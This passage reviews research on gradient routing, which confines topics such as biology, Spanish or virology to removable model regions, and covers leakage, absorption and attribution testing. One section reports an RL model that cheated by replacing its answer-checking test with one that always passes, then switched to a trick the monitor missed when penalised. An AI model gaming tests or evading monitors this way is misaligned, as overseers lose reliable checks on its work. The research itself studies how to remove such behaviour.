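Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, moved the masks from activations to weights and called the result Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM). They divide the training data into three groups:

| Text | Forward pass | Updates the region? | Updates the other weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the target topic | Everything active | Yes | No |
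| Unlabelled | Everything active | Yes | Yes |
| Labelled as unrelated | Region switched off | No | Yes |

The last group teaches the rest of the network to work without the region.

They trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia, with biology as the target topic. The region consisted of one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer. The table compares the model after ablation with two models that never saw the filtered articles. Each percentage shows how much less training compute an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss.

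| Test articles | SGTM | Biology filtered out | Biology, medicine, chemistry and environment filtered out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 99% | 95% | 96% |
| Medicine, chemistry, environment | 38% | 7% | 67% |
| General knowledge | 5% | −10% | −15% |

SGTM removed the most biology knowledge but slightly reduced general knowledge. The filtered models gained general knowledge because the saved compute went to training on other articles.

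Before ablation, however, the SGTM model was already 85 percent behind on biology. The strict masks kept biology out of the other weights, but even the complete model learned little of it. With a larger region and some shared weights that biology articles could also update, the model was 30 percent behind before ablation and 88 percent behind after. Strictly tying data to parameters can therefore keep a model from learning much of the behaviour that researchers wanted to locate.

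### Leakage

Labels are never complete, so some texts on the target topic go unlabelled and can update any weight. Leakage is the information from these texts that ends up outside the chosen parameters.

Shilov and colleagues measured it in a 64-million-parameter model that learned from English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the target. In one run, 20 percent of the Spanish data, or 144 million tokens, had no label. After ablation, the model predicted Spanish as well as an ordinary model trained on all the English data and 965,000 Spanish tokens. The leakage was therefore

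$$\frac{965{,}000}{144{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.007.$$

Leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 when at most 40 percent of the Spanish data was unlabelled. By the same definition, filtering always has a leakage of 1, because the model learns from every text the filter misses. Leakage was lower in larger models, but the models tested had only 8 to 64 million parameters. English and Spanish are also easier to separate than most topics.

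When the labels were perfect, filtering removed Spanish about as well as routing did and usually damaged English less, so the case for routing depends on some labels being missing.

### Absorption

The region also took up much of the learning from the unlabelled Spanish, which kept most of it from leaking into the other weights. Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption. They suggest that labelled texts first create useful features in the region, and that these features are also active on related unlabelled texts, where they reduce prediction errors. Smaller errors produce smaller gradients, so the other weights learn less from those texts.

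A model with two weights illustrates this. Its prediction is $c + r$, where $r$ is the region and $c$ is the rest of the network, and the right answer on the target topic is 1. Both weights start at 0. Training on labelled texts first changes only $r$, which reaches 0.8. Training on unlabelled texts on the same topic then changes both weights equally until the prediction is correct, so each gains half of the missing 0.2, or 0.1.

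| Training | $c$ | $r$ | Prediction after ablating $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled texts train $r$, unlabelled texts train both | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| The same, but with $r$ switched off on unlabelled texts | 1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| No labelled texts, unlabelled texts train both | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Absorption requires the region to be active on unlabelled texts. Cloud and colleagues compared their method with DEMix, an older design in which each kind of text uses only its own module. In DEMix, unlabelled forest stories went through the module for ordinary stories, so deleting the forest module removed nothing unless every forest story had a label.

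Shilov and colleagues provide some direct evidence for the mechanism. They trained a model with perfect labels, then measured the gradients from new texts without masks. Relative to the size of the weights, Spanish texts produced larger gradients in the Spanish region than elsewhere, and English texts produced smaller ones there. But the weights outside the region received gradients of similar size from both languages, which seems hard to reconcile with such low leakage. They suspect that the direction of the gradients matters as well as their size.

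### Results from 2026

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended routing to several topics and to models with up to 5 billion parameters. Its method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), adds a small module to each MLP for each of four topics: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. A text on one of these topics always updates that topic's modules, and it also updates the shared weights with a chosen probability (0.5 in the 800-million-parameter model). Updating the shared weights helps the model learn the topic, but it means that the labelled texts' effect on training isn't confined to their modules.

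The performance score is the share of an ordinary model's training that would give the same loss. With labels on only half the data, GRAM scored 0.60 on removed topics, where lower is better, and filtering scored 0.85. A score well above zero doesn't have to mean leakage, since general text teaches much of what any topic requires. In a smaller experiment with children's stories, a model that had never seen stories about deadlines still scored 0.65 on them. In that experiment, GRAM scored 0.94 on general performance, close to filtering's 0.96.

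Roland and colleagues attribute the advantage when labels are missing to absorption, but they didn't test this directly. They also don't know how instruction tuning would affect the separation. They say Anthropic has not used the method in its production models.

In these experiments, the missing labels were mostly random. Real classifiers tend to miss particular kinds of text, which could make absorption harder. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, studied such errors in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its own attempts. Their 8-billion-parameter model solved arithmetic puzzles and wrote the test that checked its answer, so it could cheat. An automatic monitor recognised only one way to cheat, replacing the test with one that always passes.

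When the researchers penalised the attempts that the monitor flagged, the model learned a different trick and used it about 26 percent of the time. With routing, flagged attempts updated only a removable set of extra neurons. The complete model then cheated in up to 38 percent of attempts, but it almost never cheated after the researchers removed those neurons. Without routing, the model still cheated in about 22 percent of attempts after they were removed.

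This is good evidence that routing can localise a behaviour, but weaker evidence for absorption, because the undetected tricks never became common in the routed run. In six toy tasks with a much smaller model, undetected forms of cheating disappeared along with the detected ones. But training in those tasks also penalised detected cheating while the removable neurons were switched off, so routing may not have been the only cause.

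### Reading a behaviour from its region

Even when the virology region is quiet, the model may still be using some virology knowledge, because leakage may have left it in other weights. To find out how much, one has to ablate the region and test the model, preferably after trying to restore the ability with some fine-tuning. Shilov and colleagues did this with their biology model. After ablation, it needed 350 fine-tuning steps to reach the biology loss of an ordinary model, as did the more strictly filtered model. After a standard unlearning method, which alters a finished model to suppress knowledge, only 50 steps were needed.

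Because of absorption, a region also learns from texts related to the labelled ones, so activity in it doesn't show that the labelled texts are responsible. In the California experiment, someone who saw activity in the chosen dimension might conclude that the model was about to write "California" when it was about to write "Oregon".

The labelled texts can also affect weights that the mask stops them from updating. In the two-weight model, these texts never update $c$, yet $c$ ends at 0.1 when training includes them and at 0.5 when it doesn't. They train the region, which changes the model's errors on later texts and therefore what every other weight learns. Because of these indirect effects, routing doesn't replace training data attribution.

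### Models with a known answer

Researchers could still use such models to test attribution methods, because they know in advance which weights a group of texts could change. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) explains why it is hard to get correct answers to test against in any other way. If the answers came from one attribution method, other methods would score well by agreeing with it, even if it was wrong.

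Two language models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, were trained further on texts about 1,200 invented people in six groups. Each group's texts could update only that group's mask, a randomly chosen 5 percent of the eligible weights, while general text updated all weights. Masks of 1 or 2 percent were too small for the models to memorise the details reliably. A classifier could barely distinguish the weights in a mask from other weights, so it isn't easy to find them just by looking for unusual values.

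Boglioni and colleagues then applied three unlearning methods and checked whether they mainly changed the weights inside the mask. The score is the probability that a random weight inside the mask ranks above a random weight outside it, so guessing gives 0.5. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best of the three methods scored 0.515, while a comparison method that received the mask scored 0.915. The best existing method suppressed the addresses almost as well as the comparison method, but more of them resurfaced after further fine-tuning.

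These results concern unlearning. Two of the methods choose which parts of the model to edit, one of them using gradients, but the score measures the edits rather than an attribution. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2024) came closer to testing attribution by fine-tuning only selected neurons on certain sequences, in a study of methods for locating memorised text. No published study appears to have used a model trained with such masks to test influence functions or attributions between parameter components.

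The mask is an imperfect ground truth for judging attributions between components. To recall an invented person's phone number, a model also needs weights that recognise names and move information between tokens. These can lie outside the mask, so an attribution method that ranks them highly may be right. A fairer standard would be the effect of ablating the masked weights, which would show how much the answer depends on them.

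The shape of the mask also matters, because changes to randomly scattered weights generally can't be written as a few rank-one matrices, so VPD could fail to isolate them even if it worked perfectly. A mask that covers all of one neuron's input weights is a single row of a matrix, and any change to a single row has rank one. Boglioni and colleagues tried masks made of whole neurons and attention heads, and the models memorised the details about equally well, so a test designed for VPD seems feasible.

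The filtering baselines of Shilov and colleagues and Roland and colleagues could already serve as the retrained models for testing influence functions, but only for the removal of a whole topic. A good result would also apply most clearly to routed models, whose knowledge may be easier to locate than that of a normally trained model.
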